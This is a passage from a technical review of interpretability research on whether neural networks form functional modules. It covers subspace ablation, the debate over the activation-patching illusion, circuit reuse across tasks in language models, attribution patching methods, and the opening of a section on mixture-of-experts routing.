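In the softplus network, 74 per cent of units varied more than three times as much in one task as in the other, so even a simple ranking of units gave a clear dissociation. In the tanh network only 30 per cent did, and removing them damaged the other task too much. A trained permutation raised the index only to 0.08. Rotation made the largest difference, which supports Driscoll and colleagues' suggestion that tanh networks have functional groups that aren't aligned with units.

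The exact numbers should be treated with some caution. The scores for invertible maps are the highest across all the subspace sizes and stretching limits the researchers tried. During training, they also kept the version of each map that caused the largest intended drops in a preliminary test. Both choices favour high scores. The search is also imperfect, since an invertible map should never do worse than a rotation, but one did in the softplus network.

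These advantages weren't enough to produce a dissociation between tasks that overlap. The researchers paired the decision task with a version that adds a delay, and with another in which the network must ignore one of two modalities. The best index for any of these pairs was 0.052. This would be expected if the tasks share a decision mechanism, as the clusters and motifs in similar networks suggest.

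A second experiment, similar to the one with the two-cue network, gave ten tanh networks noisy evidence about motion and colour and a cue for which of the two to report. The intact networks were right 87.2 per cent of the time on both. Invertible maps separated the two functions, but permutations and rotations did not, whatever the size of the subspaces.

| Removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
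|---|---|---|
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else (z_res) | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The smaller intended drop is 31.4 points and the larger unintended drop is 3.6, so the index is about 0.28. This result is stronger than it looks because, with only two possible answers, a network that had completely lost one task could still be right half the time by chance, and its accuracy would fall by only about 37 points.

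The last row shows that the two modules don't account for the whole computation. The remaining activity contributes to both tasks, and Saha and colleagues describe its contents as shared or redundant.

They also used linear regression to find the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion evidence, and another for colour. Each explained about three-quarters of the variance, but removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The networks therefore did not depend on the directions that best predicted the evidence.

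### Content and style in vision models

To study vision models, Saha and colleagues redrew 800 photographs in the styles of 800 paintings. They trained one subspace to group images by content (the scene) and another to group them by style. They tested the subspaces on 100 new scenes, each drawn in the same 100 new styles, so every image had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style.

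They measured separation by looking at each image's 99 nearest neighbours. The style ratio is the share of neighbours with the same style in the style subspace, divided by the share in the content subspace. The content ratio is the reverse, and a ratio of 1 means that the two subspaces don't differ. Swin-Base, a transformer for images, gave these results:

| Map | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
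| Permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Orthogonal | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Invertible | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Choosing whole units therefore achieved almost nothing. A rotation separated the properties moderately well, and stretching the space roughly doubled both ratios.

The subspaces also generalised to images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The content subspace was better at finding images with the same shape. The style subspace was only slightly better at finding images with the same texture, because both subspaces found matching textures easily.

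Most of the other vision models gave similar results, but the ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, did not. Both of their ratios stayed below 1.3, even with invertible maps. Saha and colleagues suggest that ResNets encode style in a way that linear maps can't easily separate. The VGG networks, an older convolutional family, had style ratios of about 10 to 14, so convolution itself is probably not the reason.

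### Syntax and semantics in language models

For language models, the researchers used pairs of sentences with the same meaning and pairs with the same grammatical structure. For instance, "Birds communicate through songs in their throats when nesting" has the same structure as "Plants absorb through roots in their soil when growing". The test for meaning was whether a subspace could be used to pick out one paraphrase from among 70 sentences that shared only the original's structure. The test for syntax was whether a subspace could be used to pick out a sentence with the same structure from among sentences that shared only the original's meaning.

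The score is the proportion by which the wrong subspace does worse than the right one. For example, a syntax score of 0.94 means that the semantic subspace finds the structural match only 6 per cent as often as the syntactic subspace does. Each cell gives the syntax score followed by the semantics score, both counting only the nearest neighbour.

| Model | Permutation | Orthogonal | Invertible |
|---|---|---|---|
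| Pythia 160M | 0.17 / 0.04 | 0.95 / 0.56 | 0.98 / 0.80 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.33 / 0.16 | 0.85 / 0.67 | 0.94 / 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.85 / 0.48 | 0.95 / 0.79 |

Rotation accounts for most of the improvement, so syntax and semantics seem to lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The paper's main text misattributes the Pythia 410M figures to GPT-2 XL, as the appendix's list of all three models shows. This error doesn't affect the conclusion, because the pattern is similar in each model.

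As Saha and colleagues acknowledge, the semantics scores are less surprising than the syntax scores, because paraphrases often share words. But sentences with the same structure rarely had the same word in the same place.

*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) found a less symmetrical separation between syntax and semantics. The study averaged the activations of sentences with the same meaning, and separately of sentences with the same syntax, then removed each average as a direction. Removing the semantic direction left the similarity between syntactically matched sentences largely intact. But removing the syntactic direction reduced the similarity between sentences with the same meaning more than removing an unrelated syntactic direction did. Semantics was therefore only partly separable from syntax. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because this one removes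 a direction specific to each sentence, while the other learns fixed subspaces for all sentences.

### Whether a flexible map creates the separation

An invertible map for a network of 256 units has 65,536 adjustable numbers, so it might be flexible enough to divide any representation into two apparent modules. Saha and colleagues tested this possibility in several ways. In the networks that judged motion and colour, they compared each learned map with 100 random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts in different directions. The average index in this comparison was 0.261 for the learned maps and 0.0009 for the random ones. Maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010.

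In Swin-Base, shuffling the content and style labels brought both ratios back to about 1. The researchers also tried to separate the content of handwritten digit images from their category, meaning which digit they showed. The method failed, as it should, because the content determines the category. It could still separate the content of the same images from their style.

These controls make it unlikely that flexibility alone explains the results. However, some of the maps for Swin-Base stretched certain directions about 10,000 times as much as others. Nearest neighbours depend on distance, so a direction in which the original representations hardly vary could dominate the comparison. Saha and colleagues found good separation across a wide range of stretching, which suggests that their result doesn't depend on these extreme maps.

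The restriction to linear maps is important. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a method for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The researcher maps the network's hidden states to the algorithm's variables, replaces the value of one variable with its value from another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues proved that, if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any network that solves a task passes this test for any reasonable algorithm for that task because, roughly speaking, the map can carry out the algorithm itself. Their main assumptions are that the hidden states preserve all the information about the input and that some hidden state can produce each output.

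They also found such maps in practice. With nonlinear maps, randomly initialised language models perfectly matched an algorithm for a simple language task, even though the models couldn't perform the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model. The proof doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn a suitable map from limited data, or that the map would work on new inputs.

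Saha and colleagues' linear maps avoid this problem, but they rely on the assumption that networks encode information linearly. If ResNets encode style nonlinearly, a more flexible map might separate it from content. That separation would be weaker evidence of modules, because more of it would come from the map itself.

### Retrieval is not ablation

A more serious limitation is that Saha and colleagues used ablation only on the recurrent networks. For vision and language models they used retrieval, which shows that a linear map can read content without much style, or syntax without much meaning. On this evidence, the subspaces are more like a pair of probes than functional modules. The distinction matters because, in the networks that judged motion and colour, the directions that best predicted the evidence had almost no effect on behaviour.

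The researchers also compared the subspaces with recordings of human brain activity. The style subspace predicted activity better in early visual areas, and the content subspace did so in higher ones. This is evidence that the subspaces capture different information, but it doesn't show that the models use them separately.

Saha and colleagues propose removing the content subspace from a vision model to see whether this harms object recognition but not texture judgements. The effect on texture judgements may be hard to test with the representations they used, which come from just before the final layer. In an ordinary image classifier, the only remaining step is to name the object, so style information may have no function at that point. Researchers might have to train an extra readout for texture or intervene at an earlier layer.

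Ablation in language models can also be misleading if researchers measure only one kind of behaviour. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined subspaces that are supposed to represent which language a model is using. Removing them can improve answers to reasoning problems by making the model switch to English or Chinese. When the researchers also required the answer to be in the language of the question, the ablation that had most improved accuracy did worse. Some information about language also survived the ablation, so the subspaces didn't contain all of it.

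### The subspace illusion

Even when an intervention has exactly the intended effect, it may work through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this for activation patching, in which researchers replace part of a network's activity on one input with its activity on another. To patch along a direction v of length 1, they compute

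h′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v,

where h_B is the original representation and h_A is the one from the other input.

The illusion arises when v combines two unrelated directions. One is disconnected, meaning the activation along it differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output. The other is dormant, meaning the activation along it could affect the output but doesn't normally vary. The patch takes the difference from the disconnected direction and writes part of it into the dormant one.

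Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units have activity (x, 0, x), and its output is 2 × h2 + h3. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant and the third carries x to the output. Suppose x is 1 and a researcher patches in activity from an input of 5 along the direction that weights the first two units equally. The hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Setting the third unit to 5 would have the same effect on the output, but the patch leaves that unit at 1.

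Ablation can produce the same illusion. If x is 5, removing the mixed direction changes (5, 0, 5) to (2.5, −2.5, 5), and the output falls to 0. The network therefore appears to depend on this direction, although the signal normally travels through the third unit.

The researchers found similar directions in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences like "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave a book to" with the name that appears only once. They looked at an MLP block that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and searched for a direction that encoded which name came first. The table shows how much patching reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100 per cent means that, on average, the model came to prefer the wrong name.

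| What the researchers patched | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| Direction found in the MLP block | 46.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| All activity in the MLP block | −8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

Most of the effect in the MLP block came from a part of the direction that the next matrix maps to zero. Such parts are easy to find because the block has 3,072 hidden units but writes to only 768 dimensions, so the matrix maps at least 2,304 dimensions to zero. Makelov and colleagues found illusory directions even after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. In the residual stream, no direction is disconnected from everything, so they removed the part that has no effect on the most important attention heads. This made little difference. They recommend searching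 in places that all the relevant information has to pass through, such as the residual stream, and checking the results in other ways.

### Whether it is really an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, describe these directions as facts about the geometry of representations, not illusions. They also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak, because patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2 per cent of the time. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that partial effects matter because several components can contribute to one answer. This seems reasonable, but it doesn't show that the direction plays a role in the model's normal computation.

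Wu and colleagues' main objection is that removing the disconnected part of a direction can discredit a genuine one. In the copying network, the third unit carries the signal, but they calculate that only 20 per cent of its effect remains after this step. That figure depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than length 1. They expected rescaling to strengthen their objection, but if the direction is rescaled to length 1, as they say Makelov and colleagues' code does, patching along it has the full effect. The illusory direction then has the full effect too, because the network's single output number depends on only one direction, so the test can't distinguish the genuine direction from the illusory one in this network.

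The two-cue network supports the broader objection. Its output depends only on h1 + h2, so the difference between the two units is disconnected. But its double dissociation depends on that difference, because the sum alone isn't enough to tell which cue was present. A module that relies on a disconnected part is suspect, but not necessarily spurious.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden layer of the copying network would make the illusory direction look like the genuine one. Their argument about GPT-2 therefore assumes that boundaries between components, such as attention heads and MLP blocks, are meaningful. Without that assumption, one could say that the MLP block contains two subspaces that both carry the signal and normally cancel each other out. They think this is unlikely, since the same directions appear with random weights.

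The controls in Saha and colleagues' study don't rule out the illusion. Random maps and shuffled answers would rarely lead to a disconnected direction that carries the right information, but training on the correct answers could. Invertible maps may make this easier, because they can read from one direction and write to another. But a recurrent network's state is the kind of bottleneck that Makelov and colleagues recommend, since all information from earlier steps has to pass through it. Removing from each subspace whatever doesn't affect later steps and repeating the ablation would test for the illusion directly, though a genuine module might also look weaker.

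A double dissociation can also occur without two subspaces. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compared changes to the direction of a language model's representations with changes of the same size to their length. Changing the direction did far more damage to general prediction. Changing the length did more damage to subject–verb agreement, lowering accuracy by 20.4 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for direction. The contrast was weaker when the changes were twice as large, at 33.5 and 12.4 per cent. Direction and length are properties of a single vector, so researchers could not remove one and leave the other in place.

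### Grouping units by their inputs or by their effects

Even after rotating a representation, researchers must still decide what it means for two parts to have the same function. Lange and colleagues found the mismatch between upstream and downstream groupings in 249 small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. They measured the similarity of hidden units in four ways. The two upstream measures were based on whether units are active together and whether they are sensitive to the same changes in the input. The two downstream measures were based on whether units affect the output similarly and whether their effects on the network's error depend on each other. They used each measure with and without normalisation, which gave eight versions.

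For each version, the researchers looked for the grouping with the highest modularity score, calculated as for wiring but with similarity in place of connections. Only measures from the same family broadly agreed, though the researchers had predicted that all of them would. Training reduced the gap between the families only slightly. Much of the agreement among downstream measures already existed in untrained networks, while the agreement among upstream measures mostly emerged during training.

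A high score may not indicate modules in the ordinary sense either. Lange and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised the score more than any other method they tried, although they had expected it to lower the score by spreading functions over many units. The number of groups hardly changed, but the units within each group became near-copies of one another, perhaps so that one could substitute for another.

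The second unit in the rotated two-cue network shows an extreme difference between upstream and downstream measures. It responds to both inputs, so an upstream measure would assign it a function, but the output doesn't depend on it. The same problem applies to subspaces. Saha and colleagues' maps for vision and language models are upstream, because they group inputs by what the representations have in common, without considering the output. Upstream and downstream groups matched poorly in Lange and colleagues' networks, so it would be risky to assume that the content subspace of Swin-Base is also the part the model uses to recognise objects.

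## Whether different tasks use different circuits

If each task has its own circuit, removing that circuit should harm the task more than removing another task's circuit would. The same parts should also recur across examples of the task, since otherwise each example would have a circuit but the task as a whole would not. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested both predictions on language models. Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks recurred across examples but weren't specific to their tasks, while circuits made of neurons were specific but hardly recurred.

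### Early evidence of reuse

Earlier studies addressed the simpler question of whether the circuits for two tasks share parts. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. One was the name task from the research on the subspace illusion, where the right answer is the name that appears only once. In the other, called Colored Objects, the prompt lists three objects with their colours and the model must name the colour of one. Of the 32 attention heads in either circuit, 25 (78 per cent) were in both.

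The two circuits also work similarly, detecting a repeated word and using it to decide which earlier word to copy. In the name task, "inhibition heads" steer the copying heads away from the repeated name. In Colored Objects, a different set of heads steers the copying heads towards the right object. The inhibition heads are active there too, but they don't help because they respond to all the colours alike.

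GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6 per cent of the Colored Objects questions correctly. Merullo and colleagues forced four heads to attend to the two wrong colours: the three inhibition heads and one head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, but the researchers had to know the right answer to choose where to direct the heads. The copying heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit. This is better evidence than the gain in accuracy.

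Other pairs of tasks had much less in common. Only three or four of the 18 components that GPT-2 Medium used to choose a plausible end date for a war also belonged to the name or Colored Objects circuits. Even the name and Colored Objects circuits overlapped less in larger models. The two tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although several heads in GPT-2 XL did the same kind of job in both tasks. A larger model has more heads that can do a given job, so it can use the same method for two tasks with different heads.

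*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) found a shared circuit in GPT-2 Small for continuing sequences of numerals, number words and months. One head detects neighbouring members of a sequence, a second carries this information to the end of the prompt, and a third attends to the most recent member. An MLP block then seems to compute the next member. Removing the third head from the circuit lowered performance by 35 per cent on numerals, 28 per cent on number words and 43 per cent on months.

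Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) tried to combine circuits in *Circuit Compositions*. They trained a small transformer on ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying and reversing, and found a circuit of neurons for each. Neither the circuit for "repeat", which outputs the whole string twice, nor the one for "reverse" could perform "echo", which repeats only the last symbol. A circuit containing the parts of both did so with 78 per cent accuracy. But the original model had already learned echo, so the combined circuit may have worked only because it included enough of the echo circuit.

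The results also show that the overlap between circuits is a poor predictor of their function. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its ends and shifting its symbols had some of the highest overlaps, but they performed worse on each other's tasks than many circuits that overlapped less.

Li and Subramani point out a more general gap in these three studies. Two tasks may share a part of the network because they use the same method, or because nearly every task needs that part. To find out which, researchers have to remove the part and test the network on unrelated tasks.

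### How attribution patching finds a circuit

Merullo and colleagues used a form of activation patching on one head at a time. This requires at least one separate run of the model for every part, which is impractical for hundreds of thousands of neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. The researcher takes a clean prompt x and a corrupted prompt x′ with a different answer, such as the same kind of sum with other numbers. The score of part c is

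score(c) = (a_c(x′) − a_c(x)) · ∂L/∂a_c,

where a_c is the part's activity and L is the log-probability of the right answer to the clean prompt. The first factor is how much the activity would change, and the second is how sensitive L is to a small change.

This estimate fails when a part's effect has levelled off. Suppose L = min(a, 1), so that L rises with the activity a until a reaches 1 and then stays constant. If a is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching lowers L by 1. But the slope at a = 3 is zero, so the estimate is zero.

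A variant called EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages the slope over several points between the two prompts. At a = 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4. The score is then −3 × 0.4 = −1.2, close to the true effect of −1.

Relevance patching (RelP) uses the same difference in activity but replaces the ordinary gradient with one computed using modified rules. These rules treat some quantities, such as attention patterns, as constants and are designed to preserve the total credit from layer to layer. EAP-IG and RelP both estimate the effect of patching, so ideally they would find the same circuits.

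### Consistency and specificity across six tasks

Li and Subramani applied both methods to five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the name task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and easy and challenging science questions from a benchmark called ARC. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers treated the highest-scoring 10 per cent of parts as that example's circuit. The task's circuit was the set of parts found in at least half of the examples' circuits. They ran this analysis once on components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and once on individual MLP neurons.

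They used four measures:

- Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.
- Necessity is how much more accuracy falls when one removes the task's circuit than when one removes a random set of the same size, as a fraction of normal accuracy.
- The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy from removing the task's own circuit, minus the average drop from removing the other tasks' circuits.
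- Overlap is the number of parts in both of two circuits, divided by the number in either.

For example, suppose a model gets 90 per cent of additions right. Removing the addition circuit lowers its accuracy to 30 per cent, removing a random set of parts lowers it to 75 per cent, and removing another task's circuit lowers it to 35 per cent on average. Necessity is (75 − 30)/90 = 0.5, so the addition circuit clearly matters. But accuracy drops by 60 points without the addition circuit and by an average of 55 points without another task's circuit. The specificity gap is therefore 5 points, which means the other circuits matter almost as much for addition.

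Suppose the addition circuit has 24 parts, the logic circuit has 22, and they share 18. Together they contain 24 + 22 − 18 = 28 different parts, so their overlap, the fraction of those parts that they share, is 18/28, or about 0.64. Two random sets, each containing a tenth of a large model's parts, would have an overlap of about 0.05.

The table gives the median reuse and the averages of the other two measures.

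| Parts and method | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

So components passed only the consistency test, and neurons passed only the specificity test. The researchers removed parts by setting their activity to zero, and they got similar results when they set it to an average instead.

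Neurons can matter a lot to a task even when few of them recur, because reuse measures the share of an example's circuit that recurs. In Gemma 2 2B, an example's circuit contained about 24,000 neurons, while a task's circuit contained about 2,200 on average. Removing these 2,200 could still do severe damage. Taking a fixed 10 per cent of neurons may also include many that hardly matter, which would lower reuse. But neurons recurred much less than components at every circuit size tested, down to 1 per cent.

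Some circuits were exceptions to these averages. Removing the neuron circuit for the name task had no effect on accuracy in that task. Boolean logic circuits had low necessity whether they consisted of components or neurons. Gemma 2 2B was barely better than chance at Boolean logic to begin with, so it had little accuracy to lose.

Li and Subramani also tried features from sparse autoencoders, in Gemma 2 2B only. These behaved much like neurons. Average reuse was 17.3 per cent, compared with 9.4 per cent for neurons in the same model, and the specificity gap was 28.3 per cent of normal accuracy, compared with 29.7 per cent for neurons. The feature circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits but not much more consistent.

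The component circuits weren't identical, so the researchers also removed only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. In most cases, this harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. Addition was the exception. Removing the components exclusive to its circuit cut accuracy on addition by 95 per cent and on the other tasks by an average of 25 per cent. In the two Llama models, the addition circuits contained essentially all 28 MLP blocks and the circuits for the challenging ARC questions contained fewer, so the components exclusive to addition included whole blocks. This is evidence of some specialisation, but not of a small mechanism for adding.

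### Disagreement between attribution methods

The two methods' component circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did. Both overlaps are well above what random sets of components would give, so neither method selects components at random, but the two methods select substantially different ones.

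Much of the overlap between tasks comes from MLP blocks, which EAP-IG tends to select. MLP blocks made up 93.5 per cent of the EAP-IG circuits in one Gemma model and 98.5 per cent in the other. Each Gemma model has only 26 MLP blocks, and its component circuits contained about 24 components, so the circuits for any two tasks had to share most of their components. The Gemma circuits for Boolean logic and the name task were identical.

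The circuits contain most of the MLP blocks, which weakens the evidence that components aren't specific to tasks. A model with nearly all its MLP blocks removed would probably fail at almost anything, and if removing any circuit ruins every task, the specificity gap must be close to zero. The random sets are also a poor comparison. Li and Subramani designed them to have the same mix of heads and blocks as the circuit, but that is impossible when the circuit contains most of the blocks.

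RelP's component circuits depended less on MLP blocks. Their specificity gap was about 13 points in the Gemma models but close to zero in the Llama and Qwen models. Their average necessity was only 0.11, so removing them was not much worse than removing random parts.

The contrast between components and neurons appears with both methods, so it is more reliable than the contents of any one circuit. Two circuits found by the same method may look similar partly because that method tends to favour certain parts. Mondorf and colleagues had a related problem when they found notably different circuits after replacing missing activity with zero instead of an average.

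### Language and arithmetic

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) also used EAP-IG in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, but they found more separation between tasks than Li and Subramani did. They studied ten tasks in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their circuits consisted of connections between components, and in their main analysis each circuit contained the top 2.5 per cent of connections.

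They tested whether task B's circuit could perform task A. To do this, they ran the model on a clean prompt for task A but replaced the signal on every connection outside B's circuit with the signal from a corrupted prompt. If m is the model's preference for the right answer, the circuit's faithfulness is

(m_circuit − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted).

A score of 1 means B's circuit is enough to restore the model's normal preference, and 0 means it doesn't help at all.

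The circuits for arithmetic in digits ("2 * 1 + 3") and in words ("two times one plus three") were similar. The circuits for spelling out an expression and for calculating it were less similar, even though both tasks start with the same expression. So the circuits seemed to depend more on what the model had to do than on the symbols in the prompt. Arithmetic circuits were generally poor at linguistic tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and vice versa.

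Kisako and colleagues also compared two tasks that might be expected to share a mechanism. In one, the model had to identify which part of an arithmetic expression to calculate first, and in the other, the main word of the innermost phrase in a sentence. Both require the model to work out how smaller parts form larger ones, but neither task's circuit could perform the other task. The circuits for calculating and for choosing what to calculate first weren't fully interchangeable either. The researchers suggest that the models may not do arithmetic step by step as people do.

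These results don't necessarily conflict with Li and Subramani's. Two circuits can contain the same MLP blocks but connect them differently. Such circuits would overlap heavily in components but not in connections. The studies also used different tests. Kisako and colleagues tested whether one task's circuit was sufficient for another task. If it isn't, the second task may still need many of the same parts, plus some others. Showing a double dissociation would require removing each circuit and finding that the model can still do the other task. Kisako and colleagues acknowledge that low overlap doesn't establish independence, since a few important connections may support several tasks.

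*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) shows why it helps to measure both overlap and faithfulness. It compares circuits for five tasks about the form of language, such as grammar, with circuits for five tasks that use language for something else, such as reasoning or recalling facts. Circuits for the two groups had little overlap, but so did circuits for different tasks about form, so by this measure there was no single circuit for language. But circuits for tasks about form performed one another's tasks better than they performed the other group's, so they may have something in common that overlap doesn't capture.

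Different tasks may use only partly separate sets of attention heads. *K-MSHC* (Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty, 2025) reports that grammar and arithmetic share many heads of minor importance in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, while each task has a few very important heads that other tasks hardly use. A study that counts shared heads without weighting them by importance could miss this separation.

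Heads found using one task can also be useful in quite different tasks. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, chose eight heads in Pythia-410M, a small language model, for their effect on prompts made of repeated letters. Removing these heads also lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points on a task that involved weighing written reports, compared with 0.8 points for removing random heads from the same layers.

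### Whether circuit overlap predicts accuracy

If circuit overlap reflects how a model works, it should help predict what the model can do. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to solve the same addition and subtraction problems written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4 per cent in digits, 36.4 per cent in English, 17.9 per cent in Spanish and 6.8 per cent in Italian.

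De Varda and colleagues used a form of attribution patching to score how much each MLP neuron made a model prefer its own answer to a problem over its own answer to the same problem with the plus and minus signs swapped. They used the model's own answers because measuring support for the right answer, as attribution patching ordinarily does, makes little sense when a model usually gives a wrong one. For each format, they averaged each neuron's scores over the problems and took the top 1 per cent of neurons as the circuit.

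The digit circuits overlapped most with the English circuits (0.145 on average), then with the Spanish (0.078) and Italian (0.069) ones, and accuracy followed the same order. Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.005. Models with more overlap also tended to be more accurate in English (r = 0.75) and Spanish (r = 0.58), but the trend in Italian wasn't statistically significant (r = 0.47). Thirteen models is a small sample, and several come from the same family. A stronger model might also have both higher accuracy and more overlap without one explaining the other.

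Comparing problems within a single model avoids this last difficulty. For each problem, the researchers added up the scores of the neurons in the model's digit circuit. Higher totals generally went with correct answers, with median correlations of 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian. Using the circuit seems close to necessary for a correct answer but not sufficient, since answers were almost always wrong when it played little part and more likely, but still far from certain, to be right when it played a large part.

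In Llama 3.1-8B, the circuit measure predicted correct answers at least as well as probes trained on thousands of labelled problems. The model's uncertainty over its next token predicted correct answers about as well as the circuit measure in English and better in the other two languages, but the circuit measure added information in all three.

These results show that neuron circuits can capture something stable across versions of a task. They can be consistent with Li and Subramani's low figures for reuse because the two studies combine examples differently. Averaging over many problems can reveal neurons that often matter, even if each problem also relies on many others.

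*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that the most important neurons for arithmetic form a compact core shared by symbols, computer code and word problems, while less important neurons tend to be specific to one format.

### Three explanations and what they mean for editing

One explanation for the overlap between component circuits is that tasks share general-purpose components. In Llama 3.2-3B, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads belonged to all six of Li and Subramani's circuits. One of these heads mostly attended to the start of the text, as heads often do when they contribute little. Another attended to whatever the task was about, with 34 per cent of its attention on the digits in addition and 47 per cent on the names in the name task. This head could be a reusable component for finding relevant words. The researchers didn't determine what the MLP blocks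 do.

If this explanation is right, editing a model's weights to change one behaviour could affect many others. Lan and colleagues gave this as a reason to look for shared circuits. Anyone editing the weights would need to test unrelated tasks after every change, even if they had found the right circuit. But unlike removing a shared block, making a small change to it could leave most behaviours intact if the change affected the block's output only on certain inputs.

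A second explanation is that components are too coarse a unit. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use the same block without using the same part of it. Circuits made of neurons are task-specific, which supports this explanation. But neurons may be too fine a unit, or the wrong one. Subspaces or the pieces found by parameter decomposition might give a better combination of consistency and specificity, although sparse autoencoder features did not.

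On this view, precise editing is possible if researchers can find the right units, as Bushnaq and colleagues' emoticon edit suggests. Li and Subramani say their results apply less directly to methods that change a direction in a model's activations, since these don't alter whole components. They also cite earlier evidence that researchers can't straightforwardly infer where to edit a behaviour from where it occurs.

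The third explanation is that the circuit varies with the input. The clearest evidence comes from the name task in Gemma 2 2B. Removing the 256 autoencoder features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100 per cent. Removing the most important features for each example reduced the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, a more than 100,000-fold drop in probability. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples.

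We would expect this if some features stand for particular names. The model could still have a single mechanism for copying a name and apply it to different features each time. A fixed list of features would miss this mechanism. Li and Subramani suggest that a circuit might be better defined as a "soft" or "fuzzy" set of parts that varies across inputs.

This would mean that an edit based on a few examples could fail on others, even within one task. Anyone editing a model would have to test many versions of the same request, with different names and wordings, as well as unrelated tasks. It might work better to find and change the rule that determines which features the model uses on each input, instead of changing the features.

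The second explanation seems to account best for the difference between components and neurons, since two specific mechanisms can occupy the same MLP block. It doesn't explain the name task, where the important features changed from one example to the next. The evidence for general-purpose machinery is weaker because it comes largely from MLP blocks that one attribution method selects for almost every task, and nobody in these studies has identified what those blocks do.

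## What experts specialise in when routing is built in

Researchers who look for circuits in an ordinary transformer have to decide where one part ends and another begins. In a mixture of experts (MoE), the designers decide this before training. They replace the MLP block in most or all layers with many parallel blocks, called experts, and add a router that sends each token to a few of them. They do this mainly for efficiency, since the model can have many parameters but use only a fraction of them on each token. *OLMoE* (2024) describes a model with 64 experts in each layer, eight of which process each token, so it uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token.

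An MoE model therefore uses different parts for different inputs by design. But its experts are functional modules only if each has its own function. The design doesn't guarantee this, since one expert could do several unrelated jobs or many experts could share the same job.

### How the router selects experts and balances their load

The router is usually a single matrix P with one row per expert. It multiplies the token's representation h by this matrix to get a score for each expert, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

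g = Ph

p_i = exp(g_i) / Σⱼ exp(g_j)

The k experts with the highest weights then process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs:

y = Σ p_i E_i(h), summed over the k selected experts.

Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2, and a token's scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The weights are then 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Only the first two experts process the token, and the output is 0.64 E₁(h) + 0.24 E₂(h). Some models rescale the selected weights to add up to 1, which would make them 0.73 and 0.27.

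Left to itself, training tends to concentrate on a few experts. An expert that the router selects often gets more training, so the router comes to select it even more often. Most developers counter this with a load-balancing loss,

L = N Σ f_i q_i,

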